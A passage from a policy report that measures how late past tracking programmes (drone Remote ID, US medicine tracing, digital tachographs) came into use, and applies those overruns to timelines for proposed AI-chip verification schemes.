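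The manufacturers' deadline slipped because the standard they needed came late. The rule set out what a drone had to do but left industry to propose how, and manufacturers couldn't use a method to comply until the FAA had accepted it. A standards body submitted one in May 2022. According to the Federal Register's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), the FAA accepted it on 11 August, 36 days before the deadline. The agency then said it might not penalise manufacturers who missed the deadline by up to three months. Commerce could cause the same problem if its chip rule required a "trusted landmark server" but it didn't decide in time what qualified as one.

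Radio modules for older drones were scarce and expensive, and some owners couldn't get the firmware updates they needed. As of August 2023, the FAA had approved 412 applications for areas where drones could fly without Remote ID, and another 1,206 were waiting, according to its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023). That policy eased enforcement for six months, and full enforcement began on 16 March 2024 (FAA, 2024).

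But the police still couldn't make full use of the system. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (June 2024) found that the FAA was building a way for them to look up a drone's registered owner but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. Local police forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. Because the drones were transmitting before the people meant to act on the signals were ready, the chip schedules count first use only from the day analysts are on duty.

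Reliable published costs are mostly forecasts of what the private sector would pay. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet to private service companies, a design much closer to landmark servers. It expected that version to cost $582 million over ten years, according to NERA, a consultancy hired by the drone maker DJI. The Mercatus Center's *Refine the FAA's Remote ID Rules to Ensure Aviation Safety*, a critical comment from a research centre, puts subscriptions to the service companies at $241.7 million and manufacturers' costs at $134.6 million. The FAA dropped the internet version from the final rule because it hadn't foreseen many of the difficulties. Drone Analyst, a blog, reported that the FAA estimated the final rule would cost $26.6 million a year. That is about $11 a year for each of the roughly 2.4 million drones in GAO's figures for the end of 2022.

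### Electronic tracing of medicines

A US law of November 2013 gave the medicines industry ten years to build a system for tracing each package electronically. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies would pass on each package's serial number with the goods. The requirement took effect on 27 November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave companies another year to stabilise their systems, then granted further exemptions.

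By October 2024 many companies had connected their systems but still couldn't exchange data reliably, according to Akin Gump's *In Effort to Avoid Supply Chain Disruptions, FDA Extends DSCSA Exemptions* (2024). Under strict enforcement, a mistake in a file might have held up medicines. The new dates in FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period* followed the order of the supply chain: 27 May 2025 for manufacturers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for larger pharmacies. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) confirmed that the first two took effect.

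The programme is still unfinished. In August 2026 the FDA extended the exemption for small pharmacies to 27 November 2027, four years after the original date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the exemption covers companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, and the agency first wants to finish assessing how the rules would affect them. There seems to be no official figure for the total cost.

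Chip owners could split in the same way. The large cloud companies have engineers who can connect a landmark service quickly, while a university with one server may have nobody free to do it. A registry that combines records from makers, resellers and owners will also need time to correct mismatched serial numbers after everyone has connected.

### Calculating the overrun

The overrun compares the delay with the time that the plan allowed:

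overrun = (actual start − planned start) / (planned start − start of preparation).

Preparation starts with the technical specification for tachographs, the final rule for drones and the law itself for medicines.

| Programme | Time allowed | Planned start | Actual start | Delay | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tachograph | 24 months | August 2004 | May 2006 | 21 months | 87% |
| Remote ID, manufacturers | 20 months | September 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months | 15% |
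| Remote ID, operators | 32 months | September 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months | 19% |
| Medicines, manufacturers | 120 months | November 2023 | May 2025 | 18 months | 15% |
| Medicines, wholesalers | 120 months | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months | 18% |
| Medicines, larger pharmacies | 120 months | November 2023 | November 2025 | 24 months | 20% |
| Medicines, small pharmacies | 120 months | November 2023 | November 2027 at the earliest | At least 48 months | At least 40% |

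A chipmaker that adds a reporting function is closest to the drone manufacturers and operators, private firms that have to exchange records are closest to the larger medicine companies, and a government root authority with licences is closest to the tachograph. The last column multiplies the middle estimate for first use by the overrun of the closest programme. The other two columns apply the smallest and largest overruns among the completed launches.

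| Scheme | First use, 15–87% overrun | Full coverage, 15–87% overrun | First use with the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker reports locations | 17–28 months | 31–50 months | 18 months |
| Accredited firms verify and inspect | 25–41 months | 39–64 months | 26 months |
| Government issues operating licences | 39–64 months | 67–108 months | 64 months |

These adjustments may count some delay twice. The overruns of 15% to 87% are relative to official dates, whereas the middle estimates already allow for slow hiring and late funding. Applying the overruns to the one-year deadline in the June text is arguably fairer and gives 14 to 22 months. The unadjusted estimates for the two reporting schemes, 15 and 22 months, fall within that range.

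Delays may also be longer than these overruns, which leave out the years before preparation started. The EU took almost four years to get from its tachograph law to a specification, and the FAA took four and a half to get from its instruction to a final rule. The chip schedules allow no more than 18 months for that stage. BIS has a firmer deadline and can accept audits while it works out technical standards, but if its rule did take four years, the middle dates for first use would become 48, 58 and 59 months. The overruns also don't account for the risk of cancellation, because they come from three programmes that survived. Clipper and BIS's approval scheme for foreign data centres never reached full use.

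The percentages are only a rough guide because there are so few cases. Manufacturing problems contributed to delays in the tachograph and drone modules. The other causes of delay were certificates, a standard awaiting approval, a queue of applications, unreliable data and unfinished legislation. Most of these are institutional tasks, which an estimate covering only the technology would have missed.

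### Questions for any estimate

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given serious efforts. One scheme it describes needs new verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. "A few years" is compatible with the 34 to 64 months for operating licences, but the claim doesn't specify when serious efforts begin, so it is hard to test. These questions would make it, and other estimates, easier to judge:

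1. What starts the clock: a decision, a signed law, a final rule or the arrival of money?
2. What stops it: a demonstration, the first check with legal force or coverage of most chips?
3. Which of the five components does the estimate include, and who would run each one?
4. Which task sets the date, and what does that task have to wait for?
5. Is each duration measured, borrowed or assumed? If it is borrowed, how late was the programme it came from?
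6. Whose approval does the schedule depend on, and what happens if a standards body, a host government or a large customer takes six months longer?
7. If a third of owners aren't ready on the day, will officials enforce the rule or postpone it?
8. Who will be at work on the first morning to act on a failed check?
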